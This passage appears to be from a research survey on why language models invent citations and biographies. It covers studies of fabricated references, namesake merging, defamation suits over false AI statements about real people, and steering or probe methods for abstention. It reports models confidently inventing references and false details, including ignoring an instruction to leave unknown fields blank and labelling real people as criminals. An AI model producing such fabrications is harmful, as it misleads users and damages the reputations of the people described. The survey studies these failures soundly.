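Studies differ on which citation errors count as hallucinations rather than ordinary mistakes. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if it leaves out a legitimate author. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, does not if the remaining details are correct and identify the work. Its first checks flagged 225 references, typically with a real title but inconsistent authors, and it treated these only as possible hallucinations. Overall rates are therefore hard to compare across studies.

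Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, shows how much the measured rate of invented citations depends on the threshold for counting a reference as real. Naser asked ten models for references in four fields and compared 69,557 of them with three databases. Each reference could score up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and it needed 80 to count as real. About 42% scored below 80, but only 17% scored below 65.

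Most of the references between the two thresholds cited real papers but contained errors. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 of them, it found 71. Of all the references that scored below 80, 31% scored 50 to 64, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. Naser interprets those that scored 50 to 64 as corrupted versions of real titles.

These shares don't show how often the models had a particular paper in memory. Titles in the same field share many words, so a title a model assembles from common terms will usually resemble a real one. The scoring also counts a reference as real when its title and year are correct but its authors are entirely wrong, because it still scores 80.

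### Nonexistent references in published papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many invented references end up in scientific papers. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

The team searched for each title in an index built from two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, and helped correct titles that the software had extracted badly. That left 1.54% without a match. The team looked those up in Google Scholar and classed the ones it still couldn't verify as unmatched.

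An unmatched reference isn't necessarily invented. Some papers had unmatched references before ChatGPT, mostly because of formatting problems or obscure sources, and the rate was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues used that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, 2025 papers in the four collections would contain 146,932 invented references.

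This estimate is conservative. The team checked only whether titles existed, so they counted a real title as valid even if it was listed with the wrong authors or the paper did not support the claim. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference could pass once enough authors had copied it.

The method estimates a total but doesn't identify which references a language model invented. In principle, something else that changed after 2022 could account for part of the excess. But the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the link to language models.

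The percentages are far lower than those from tests that ask models for references, because many authors find their own references or check the model's suggestions. Later checks remove few of the invented references that remain. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and found that 85% of the nonexistent references were still in the journal versions.

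### Credit to prominent researchers

Zhao and colleagues also examined the researchers credited with invented papers in the arXiv references. These names were 22% less likely than those of other cited authors to match a real researcher's profile. Those that did match belonged to more prominent researchers, who had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in a comparison sample of real references.

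This result suggests that exposure affects which names a model writes, since it has probably seen the names of prominent researchers more often. It doesn't show that recognising a name made the model less likely to abstain, because the names are in the answer rather than the question. A prominent researcher is a likely guess for the author of a paper in their field, just as a big city is a likely guess for a basketball player's birthplace.

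The valid references in the same papers also favoured prominent researchers. If language models supplied many of those too, the models may favour prominent researchers whether or not the cited paper exists.

Part of the difference may come from how the team matched names to people. They accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's own work. A prolific researcher has more papers that could pass this test by chance, whereas a little-known author of a real paper has at least that paper to match. People using the models may also have affected the result by deleting references with unfamiliar names when they checked their lists.

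Zhao and colleagues measured the researchers' careers, not how often their names appeared in training text or how strongly a model recognised them. Their results also include many invented references whose authors match no real researcher, and recognition of an author's name can't explain those.

### Better-known and lesser-known topics

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, varied how well known the topic was. They had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other about digital treatments. They then searched several databases for all 176 references and found that 35 did not exist:

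| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialised review | Invented, both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder (best known) | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder (least known) | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

GPT-4o invented far fewer references about depression than about binge eating disorder or body dysmorphic disorder. Among the real references, 64% of those about depression had no errors, compared with 60% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

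The specialised review of binge eating disorder had the highest rate, but this is weak evidence that errors peak at medium familiarity. The difference between it and the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder could easily be due to chance. Each figure for a single type of review also comes from only one response, so an unlucky response could account for it.

The three disorders differ in how much has been published on them as well as in how familiar they are. Researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues asked for at least 20 references, preferably from the last ten years, so even a model that recalled the smaller literatures well could run short of suitable papers. The names of all three disorders surely appeared in GPT-4o's training data, so the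 study doesn't compare familiar names with unseen ones.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that 27% of GPT's references on neurocritical care, a niche medical specialty, did not exist, compared with 50% of Grok's. We can't tell how much the field's obscurity contributed to these rates without the same test in a better-known specialty.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested a much wider range of topics. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the average score on a topic roughly followed this formula:

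quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters would score 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural school dropout. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores.

One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references. The other four compared its results with human judgements and found that it never labelled an invented reference as real.

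The kind of error changed with model size. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. It was probably filling in common surnames, which requires no familiarity with any particular researcher. Larger models more often recalled a real paper but got some of its details wrong. In the Llama family, the share of references that the service could not verify at all fell from 42% with 8 billion parameters to 13% with 405 billion.

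Smith and colleagues told the models to provide only the list, and they record just one refusal. Because the models almost always answered, their errors should fall steadily as exposure grows. The scores broadly fit this, although S measures how much people have written about a topic rather than how often a model has seen any one paper.

### Citation counts of individual papers

Niimi's study compares papers with different citation counts. GPT-4.1 recommended five papers on each of 20 computing topics, and Niimi checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 were to real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 were to papers that did not exist.

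Among the real papers, those with more citations had more accurate references. The similarity of the reference to the true record had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts. Its accuracy on co-authors and journals improved only from about 1,000 citations, and its accuracy on the year was almost unrelated to citations.

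Many of these papers fit the definition of a partly familiar name, because GPT-4.1 could produce the title and first author but not the rest. It often filled the gaps with false details, even though the prompt told it to leave a field blank if it was unsure. Niimi argues that the required format, which allowed no explanations, still discouraged the model from admitting ignorance.

Niimi also estimates that GPT-4.1 begins to move from making up references to recalling them at about 90 citations, and that it reproduces them almost perfectly from 1,248 citations. The second threshold is only the lowest citation count among the papers it reproduced that well. The model still made errors on papers with more citations, such as giving the wrong journal and year for one with 12,218.

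Even well-known papers can cause errors if they resemble one another. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Goodfellow's team wrote two famous papers with almost the same main title, and other researchers have written surveys of the subject. The model apparently combined these titles. More training on each paper might not prevent such an error, because the model's training already covered both well.

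In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names for 931 papers and asked for the full bibliographic details. If a paper had three or more authors, they gave only the first. All three models could search the web, but only 51% of their entries were entirely correct. The accuracy of individual details was 28 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for highly cited older ones.

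Most of the recent papers could not have been in the models' training data. They provide names that are unseen but real, so questions about them have correct answers. The models did worse on these names than on familiar ones, but web search complicates the comparison. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 60% for those published in 2025 to 35% for those published in 2026, although its training had ended before either group appeared. Search engines had probably indexed fewer of the newest papers.

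Naser's models, which had no web search, also did worse on recent work. They gave unverified references 74% of the time when asked for "recent and influential" ones, compared with 55% for "seminal and foundational" ones, and all ten models did worse on the recent ones. A model may never have seen the recent papers it is asked for, so unseen papers probably contribute to invented references alongside partly familiar ones.

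### Asking separately who wrote a paper

A model that has learned who wrote a paper should name the same authors each time someone asks. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test for invented references. Chatbots later gave the wrong title for the dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the co-authors.

The team had each model suggest 1,000 titles on computing topics and counted a title as invented if a Bing search found no match. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles. They then asked each model in three separate sessions who had written each work, and had the same model estimate how closely the author lists agreed. For comparison, they also asked it directly whether the work existed.

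Agreement between GPT-4's author lists separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.88, and the best direct question reached 0.89. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking for the authors worked better than asking directly. Combining both methods gave the best results. None of the methods worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models.

Asking for the authors failed to expose an invented title when it resembled a famous one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. In all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. For another invented title that began with "Exploratory Data Analysis", two of the three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book of that name. A familiar phrase in the title repeatedly led to the same wrong answer, so consistent answers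 did not show that the work existed.

The test can also fail on a real title. A model that has learned the title but not the authors may give different names each time, so the test can't distinguish this partly familiar title from an invented one.

Naser's results suggest that comparing titles across models is a useful way to check them. Titles produced by only one of the ten models matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 96% for titles produced by at least three. Different models tend to invent different titles but produce the same well-known real ones.

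### Real papers and unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues' main benchmark tests whether models accurately report the contents of the papers they cite. Its research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers had 5 to 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. Each model answered a question and two follow-ups and had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging system then looked up each source, read the full text where it could, and checked the reference and the claim.

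The last column in the table is calculated from these two failure rates and the share of claims with either fault:

| Model | Wrong reference | Content not supported | Not supported, among claims with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |

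When Claude worked without web search, about three-quarters of the claims it attached to correct references were not fully supported by the source. Models therefore often give a correct reference for a paper without accurately reporting its contents. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because titles appear in many places online, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text.

A reference failed grading if any detail was wrong, so the 38.6% includes real papers with errors as well as invented ones. A claim failed if the source supported only part of it. The judging system agreed with human annotators about content 88% of the time on a sample of more than 120 claims.

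An unsupported claim may still be true. The models had to cite something for every claim, so a model that had learned a fact without its source might cite a paper that seemed suitable but didn't support the claim.

The demand for sources may have encouraged the model to guess, regardless of whether it recognised a paper. Fan and colleagues report that models abstained much more often in a separate experiment with short questions, some about invented papers, than in these long answers. Comparing how often claims failed for rarely cited and famous sources could test the effect of familiarity here.

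Web search reduced wrong references to about 7% for both models, but it reduced unsupported content much more for Claude than for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so web search gave them a correct title but not the paper's contents.

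## Wrong biographies and merged identities

When asked about a person, a language model can go wrong in two largely unrelated ways. It may link the name to a profession and fill the gaps with details typical of that profession. It may also combine facts about two people with the same or similar names, producing a biography that describes no real person even if each fact is true of one of them.

### A typical career for a real researcher

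In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the replies against his own life. He is a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm. Of the 33 models in the results table (29 in the abstract), 13 made no errors, six made one or two, and 14 made at least four. Monperrus knows of nobody else with his name, so the errors are unlikely to come from a namesake.

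| Detail | Correct answer | Some of the models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 1981 | 1978 |
| University of his PhD | Rennes 1 | Bordeaux, Lille |
| Year of his PhD | 2008 | 2007, 2009 |
| Topic of his PhD | Model-driven software engineering | Aspect-oriented programming, genetic algorithms, debugging, program analysis |
| Postdoctoral position | TU Darmstadt | McGill, INRIA, Gothenburg |

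The prompt contained only the name. A model could guess a French university from the name's spelling, but the spelling doesn't suggest software engineering. At least nine of the 20 models that made errors gave false details from that field, such as crediting him with GenProg, a bug-fixing tool that other people built. These models had almost certainly linked his name to the field in training, so their errors are unusually clear natural examples of confabulation about a partly familiar name.

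The wrong details mostly differed from model to model. Four models gave four different thesis topics, and five gave five different names for his research group. This suggests that the models were making up details, not repeating a false statement they had all read. However, three models credited him with a European Research Council grant he never had, which is a reasonable guess for a successful European researcher. The two models that gave 1978 as his birth year both came from OpenAI, and they could have learned it from the same page.

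An error-free reply doesn't mean that the model knew much about him, because the count doesn't separate accurate biographies from abstentions. Six of the 13 error-free models used first-person phrasing such as "I don't have". The shortest reply, from GPT-5-nano, had no errors. The longest, from GPT-OSS-20B, was about eight times as long and had the most errors.

Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors, but Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released at about the same time, made four. These results come from one reply per model about one person. Monperrus didn't ask about an invented researcher, so his results can't show whether the models would have made more or fewer errors about an unseen name.

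### How two people become one

A language model reads a name as a sequence of word-pieces. Two people called John Hemming have the same sequence, so the model can only use the surrounding text to work out which of them a question is about. Similar names share some word-pieces, and Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places suggests that learning about one name can change a model's answers about a similar one.

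More than one man is named John Hemming, and a page about one of them rarely mentions the others. A model trained on these pages may therefore associate one man's birth year and another's university with the name, without representing the two men separately. Both facts are then plausible when it writes a biography of "John Hemming".

How often a model mixes two people with the same name into one biography depends partly on how well known each person is. Suppose that 90% of what a model has learned about a name concerns one man and 10% concerns another, and that the model picks five facts independently in those proportions. About 41% of its biographies would then mix the two men, compared with about 94% if the split were even. A model that chose one man at the start and described only him would never mix them, but with the 90/10 split it would describe the better-known man nine times out of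 ten, even if the user meant the other. When one man is much better known, mixed biographies should therefore be rarer and biographies of the wrong person more common.

Namesakes also complicate the familiarity explanation. Ferrando and colleagues measured their known-entity feature at the last word-piece of a name, often before the model has read anything else that identifies the person. If a private citizen shares a name with a senator, the feature may be as active as it would be for the senator, and the model could then answer questions about someone it has never read about. Counting mentions of the name in the training text would overstate the model's exposure to the citizen, because all of them would refer to the senator.

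### When a better-known association wins

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a more general form of this error. When a question contains several conditions, one can dominate, and the model answers as though the others weren't there. They found that this happens even in models trained only on true statements, partly because some facts occur much more often than others in the training data.

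Their follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it named Kaplan, who wrote a different and much better-known paper on scaling laws. The correct answer was Yi Tay.

To measure the effect, the team used pairs of questions that share most of their words, X, and differ in a distinguishing part, a or b. The common question, X with a, has the answer A. The rare question, X with b, has the answer B. The measure of overshadowing is

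R = p(A | X, b) / p(A | X, a)

R is the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer to the common question, where the answer is correct. R is 0 if the model never confuses the two questions and 1 if the part that distinguishes them doesn't change how often it gives the common answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen word-pieces, with the common statements outnumbering the rare ones by between 2 and 100 to 1. They found that R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of this ratio, P:

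R = α log(P/P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, raising the ratio from 2:1 to 4:1 adds as much confusion as raising it from 50:1 to 100:1. R also rose with model size and with the length of the shared words relative to the distinguishing part. When the team fine-tuned other models on artificial facts, formulas fitted to the random sequences predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8%. The formula can't hold for every ratio, because it has no upper limit and R can hardly exceed 1.

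Questions about namesakes look like an extreme case of this. In "Who is Jeffery Battle?", only the order of two letters distinguishes the man from a Jeffrey Battle. Adding his profession would make the distinguishing part of the question longer, which should reduce the confusion. This is an extrapolation from random sequences and artificial facts, since the team didn't test pairs of people with the same name.

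*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) explains overshadowing as a competition between pathways through the model's attention heads. As with the mix-ups between scientists that Hu and colleagues studied, overshadowing seems to depend on the strength of a particular association rather than on how famous a person is.

Overshadowing can also happen when the model knows the correct fact. Zhang and colleagues argue that a very common fact can override one that is itself fairly common. DeepSeek may have learned who wrote the less famous paper and still answered "Kaplan". Some merged identities are therefore failures to use a fact the model has learned, and wouldn't count as confabulation about a partly familiar name.

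### Tests with shared names

In *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024), Sedova, Litschko and colleagues tested six models on 49 names that can refer either to a company or to something else, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing. They first confirmed that the models could describe both meanings when told which one was meant. Then they asked for a property that only one meaning has, such as Boeing's date of birth, and recorded whether the model interpreted the name correctly, without grading the fact it gave.

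| Question | Right when it concerned the model's preferred meaning | Right when it concerned the other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Name and property only | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Type stated as well, such as "person" | 99.0% | 85.1% |

The models usually took a name to mean whichever entity had more Wikipedia page views. The company Boeing has about 1.5 times as many as its founder, and without a hint no model took "Boeing" to mean the person. Tesla and Disney are better known as people, and for those names the models tended to give a birth date. The largest open model, Llama 3 70B, and the largest proprietary one, GPT-4o, did best, at around 90%, and the small Gemma model did worst. This is the opposite of the size effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, possibly because larger models also learn more about the rarer meaning.

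Two people with the same name should be harder to separate than a person and a company. A request for a birth date shows that the user means a person, but not which John Hemming.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) comes closest to measuring this problem for people. It tested how well models recognise 345 computer scientists. With citation counts held constant, models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian surnames and 44.6% of those with uniquely spelled names. Confusion with namesakes could account for part of this gap, because a correct fact about the wrong Wei Zhang gets no credit.

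Some of the gap may instead come from errors in the citation counts. The same study examined four systems researchers who appeared to be highly cited but whom models seldom recognised. Three of them had high counts because a database had wrongly credited them with the work of scientists with the same names in fields such as chemistry and medicine. Errors like this make people with common names look better documented than they are, so comparing them with others at equal citation counts will tend to exaggerate their disadvantage.

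NameRank, Li and Shi's recognition score, doesn't measure how often models described the wrong person, because their judge gave no credit for facts about a namesake.

Some evidence suggests that software can keep namesakes apart when descriptions are available. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a knowledge base built from statements that a language model produced from memory. When the software merged two entries with the same name, it was right 98% of the time. The team also checked 100 same-name pairs that the software had kept separate, and all were truly different. A companion paper, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), shows one of the failures, in which the software confused two women called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived a century apart. These figures measure how well the software sorted the entries, not whether the model had attached each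 fact to the right person.

### Joining people found by a search

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, and they can merge two people even if they learned nothing about either in training. Chiang and Lee (*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, 2024) collected 500 names that each belong to several subjects on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, they gave a model the five best-matching Wikipedia passages and told it to write a biography using only those.

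One biography, from Llama 2 13B, had Dick Hanley born in 1936 and dying in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death to a man from American football. An established scoring method, FActScore, gave this biography 100%, because it checks each fact separately and Wikipedia supports every one of them. Chiang and Lee therefore added a stricter score. If a reader would take a group of facts to be about one person, they must all be true of the same person. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

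| Model | Facts supported separately | Facts supported for the same person | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

About one in six of Llama's facts passed the first check but failed the second. ChatGPT usually avoided the problem by writing a separate biography for each person it found. In an automatic version of the test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did less than 2 points better than the 13-billion-parameter one.

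Chiang and Lee expected the models to favour the best-known person, who would be the most familiar from training. They checked the biographies that covered only one person even though the passages covered several. In 45% to 55% of these, the subject was the person with the most page views, while choosing at random would give at most 50%. Sedova and colleagues found that models clearly preferred popular meanings when answering from memory, so the preference may largely disappear when the model is given the text. If so, familiarity learned in training has little to do with this kind of merging.

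The search can also return the wrong result. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) examined 144,523 titles of scientific papers, many of which introduce a named method or system. About a fifth of the papers share such a name with at least one other, and 148 are called Prism. Given similar clues about the research, a standard keyword search ranked the right paper first 85.1% of the time if its name was unique and 59.4% if it was shared. The study covers only papers, but a search for a person with a common name faces the same difficulty.

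### Cases before courts and regulators

Several people have taken legal action over false statements that AI systems produced about them. These cases are relevant to familiarity learned in training only if the statement came from the model's memory, and the public documents rarely establish that.

The strongest candidate is Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian private citizen who asked ChatGPT who he was. The reply falsely described him as a convicted murderer. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime, according to a complaint that the Austrian data protection organisation noyb (2025) filed with Norway's regulator in March 2025. noyb also notes that OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT after he asked, which suggests that the story came from the model's memory.

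The reply correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT may have learned these details from text about him, in which case his name was partly familiar to it. It could also have guessed them without having seen his name, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a natural guess for a man with a Norwegian name, and a model that invents a family will sometimes get its size right. The complaint doesn't mention a namesake whose story the model might have repeated. In November 2026, noyb's page on the case still listed it as pending, with Ireland's data protection regulator as the lead authority since June 2025.

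Battle v. Microsoft is a much clearer case of merging, and it probably arose from search results. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran who works in technology. According to Knowing Machines, a research project on AI, Microsoft's Bing merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, who was convicted in a terrorism case. In his complaint, quoted by the law firm BCLP, the veteran says that Bing's summary linked to the other man's Wikipedia page and carried a notice that it drew on "multiple online sources".

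This is the error that Chiang and Lee measured, except that the two first names are spelled slightly differently. A model could make it without any exposure to either man, although memory may have contributed. The technologist sued for $25 million in July 2023, according to another law firm, Haynes Boone. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration and put the case on hold, so the public may never learn how the summary came about.

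Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, sued Google in February 2026 because an AI Overview had falsely identified him as a sex offender. Search Engine Journal describes AI Overviews as summaries that appear among Google's search results with links to further information. A First Nation cancelled one of his concerts after seeing the summary and later apologised publicly, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*.

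Search results are a likely source of the error because the summary included links, and a report about someone with a similar name would explain it. But a model can also add details from memory to a summary with links. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports that a notice ending the case reached the court on 29 July 2026. The radio station 105.9 The Region notes that no court had tested MacIsaac's claims by then.

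James Keene's lawsuit against Google shows why a cited source doesn't establish where a statement came from. Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*. His complaint alleges that AI Overviews falsely described him as a prisoner serving a life sentence and attributed this to Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article didn't say it. The model may have misread a page it retrieved, or added the claim from memory and attached a source to it.

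Keene's case may also involve confusion between two people with different names. In the series, he gets close to a prisoner serving a life sentence, and a model could attribute that sentence to Keene because the same articles discuss both men. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The complaint's allegations, which remain unproven, include the claim that the false statements continued until at least late September.

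Cases like these show that the errors happen and can do serious harm, but not how often they happen. Nobody knows how many other questions about people the same systems answered correctly or declined to answer. Haynes Boone counts only a handful of reported AI defamation cases, and an error can become one only if it is damaging and the person finds out about it and has the means to sue. Someone given the wrong birthplace has no reason to sue, and neither does a researcher whom three models wrongly credited with a prestigious grant.

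## Attempts to make models abstain on names they only recognise

If recognising a name stops a model from abstaining, weakening the recognition signal or requiring more than recognition before the model answers should make it decline more questions about partly familiar names. Researchers have tried to change the signal and have built separate checks that can block an answer. Every remedy will also make the model decline some questions that it would have answered correctly.

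### Moving the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B

In the follow-up study of Polish names, Brzezinka took Gemma-4-12B's average internal state for 42 famous athletes and subtracted its average for 42 obscure and 42 invented ones. This gave a direction pointing from "unfamiliar" to "familiar". Brzezinka then added or subtracted this direction at one middle layer while the model wrote its answers.

Without steering, the model declined to describe 24% of the famous athletes and 73% of the obscure and invented ones. When Brzezinka pushed its state far enough towards "unfamiliar", it declined every question about the famous athletes. A push towards "familiar" made it answer every question about the obscure and invented athletes, and it wrote fluent biographies even of the 42 who do not exist. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and often made the output nonsensical.

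This result supports the familiarity explanation better than the earlier work on Gemma 2, where adding the known-entity feature hardly reduced abstention. Brzezinka also used a smaller vector. Ferrando and colleagues added one about twice as long as the internal state, whereas Brzezinka's scaling implies that a vector 13% as long as the internal state ended refusals and one 39% as long made them universal. However, Brzezinka added the vector at every position in the text rather than only at the name and the end of the question. The change may also have exceeded the natural difference between famous and obscure names, as the original steering in Gemma 2 did.

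A second direction, taken from a later layer, separated the obscure and invented athletes that the model declined to describe from those it described. Subtracting it reduced refusals for these athletes from 73% to 36%. The two directions have little in common, which would make sense if the model's middle layers represent how familiar a name is and its later layers determine whether it declines.

This steering is flawed as a remedy because it moves every name by the same amount. It changes how familiar a name must be before the model answers, but it can't distinguish familiar names the model has facts about from those it lacks facts about. The strongest steering eliminated every correct answer about the famous athletes along with every wrong one.

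On the unfamiliar side of the comparison, only the obscure athletes' names could have been partly familiar to the model, and it already declined 81% of them, compared with 64% of the invented ones. If the model recognises the obscure names, the familiarity explanation predicts that it should decline them less often than the invented ones, but with 42 names in each group the difference could be due to chance. The direction treats obscure and invented athletes as one group, so it may reflect fame, the number of facts the model has learned about a person, or whether a name looks real.

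### Steering towards caution

Gemma 2 2B often fabricates answers about invented names even though its internal state separates them perfectly from real ones. Galeone and colleagues had reduced this with a direction that favours cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". They next rotated that direction by 15 degrees towards one that favours words of refusal such as "cannot", and tested the result on 115 new questions:

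| Questions | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 about obviously invented names | 40% declined | 73% declined |
| 30 about plausible inventions | 13% declined | 60% declined |
| 25 easy questions about real things | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| 20 obscure questions about real things | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| 10 about real names that sound invented | 60% correct | 60% correct |

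The model declined only one of the 55 real questions. With a weaker push it declined none, but it also caught fewer of the inventions (57% of the obvious ones and 33% of the plausible ones).

However, the obscure questions don't test partly familiar names. The model answered all 20 correctly before any steering, including one about the capital of Nauru, so the questions can't show whether steering prevents errors. They are still useful for showing that steering doesn't suppress facts the model knows.

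The only errors about real names were the four in the last row, and steering appears to have prevented none of them. The model's accuracy on those ten questions stayed at 60%, and the only question about a real name that it refused concerned a painting by Hieronymus Bosch. Four questions are far too few for a firm conclusion, but this is what one would expect if steering towards caution works mainly on names the model has registered as unfamiliar.

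The rotation may not have contributed much. In a pilot with 20 invented names, the model declined to answer 60% of the questions without steering, 85% with the original direction and 90% with the rotated one, so the two directions differed by one question. Galeone and colleagues did not test the original direction on the 115 new questions. They also found that a larger version, Gemma 2 9B, resisted the same steering.

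Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, controlled the wording of their questions more closely. They took questions that people had asked, such as who wrote a certain novel, and replaced the name in each with a fictional one of the same type. From 64 pairs of original and altered questions, they calculated the difference between Qwen3-4B's average internal states for fictional and real names, and they tested the resulting direction on 128 other pairs. This direction changed the model's behaviour more than one calculated from two unrelated sets of questions.

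Adding the direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more often on fictional names, but also on real ones. Subtracting it made the model confabulate. Asked when a fictional baseball team called the Eco Tough-Guys last had a no-hitter, the model normally replied that it knew of no such team. After the subtraction, it placed the team in a real league in its written reasoning and answered "June 15th, 2023".

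The steering therefore changed both whether the model declined and what it wrote about the team's existence. The results were nearly the same with reasoning switched off, so reasoning did not protect Qwen here, although it made GPT-5.2 abstain more in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

The harm done by the extra abstention on real names is hard to estimate. Itai and colleagues counted every such abstention as a mistake, but they did not grade answers, and a model with 4 billion parameters surely lacks many of the facts that people ask for. Some of these abstentions may have replaced false answers about partly familiar names, which is what a remedy should do. Grading the unsteered answers to the same questions would show how many did.

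Itai and colleagues also calculated a direction for refusing harmful requests, which overlapped slightly with the one for fictional names (a cosine of 0.19, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction). The model had previously expressed doubt when asked who played a fictional character, but when they subtracted the harmful-request direction, it named a nonexistent actress. Making a model less likely to refuse harmless requests could therefore make it confabulate more, and training it not to confabulate could make it refuse more requests in general.

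### Checks before and after an answer

A developer can leave the model unchanged and block risky answers with a separate check. A check that runs before the model answers takes little compute and can send the question to a web search instead. A check that runs afterwards can also use the answer, but the model has to answer first, sometimes several times.

Brzezinka compared the two approaches on 240 real and 80 invented Polish names. The check before the answer was a probe trained to tell real names from invented ones. The checks afterwards were semantic entropy, which compares five answers, and three detectors, adapted from earlier papers, that read the model's internal state during a single answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs for Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B, none of which ever declined:

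| Check | Real against invented names | Right against wrong answers about real names |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity probe, before the answer | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| Semantic entropy, after five answers | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.78 to 0.81 |
| Three detectors, after one answer | 0.44 to 0.72 | 0.23 to 0.86 |

The probe is clearly the best at spotting invented names, but not clearly the best at predicting errors about real ones. Its highest score in the last column, 0.91 for Qwen, is based on only seven names that the model usually described correctly. For Bielik, which had more correct answers, semantic entropy scored 0.81 and the probe 0.76. Checking whether the answers agree can catch some errors about recognised names that checking the name alone would miss.

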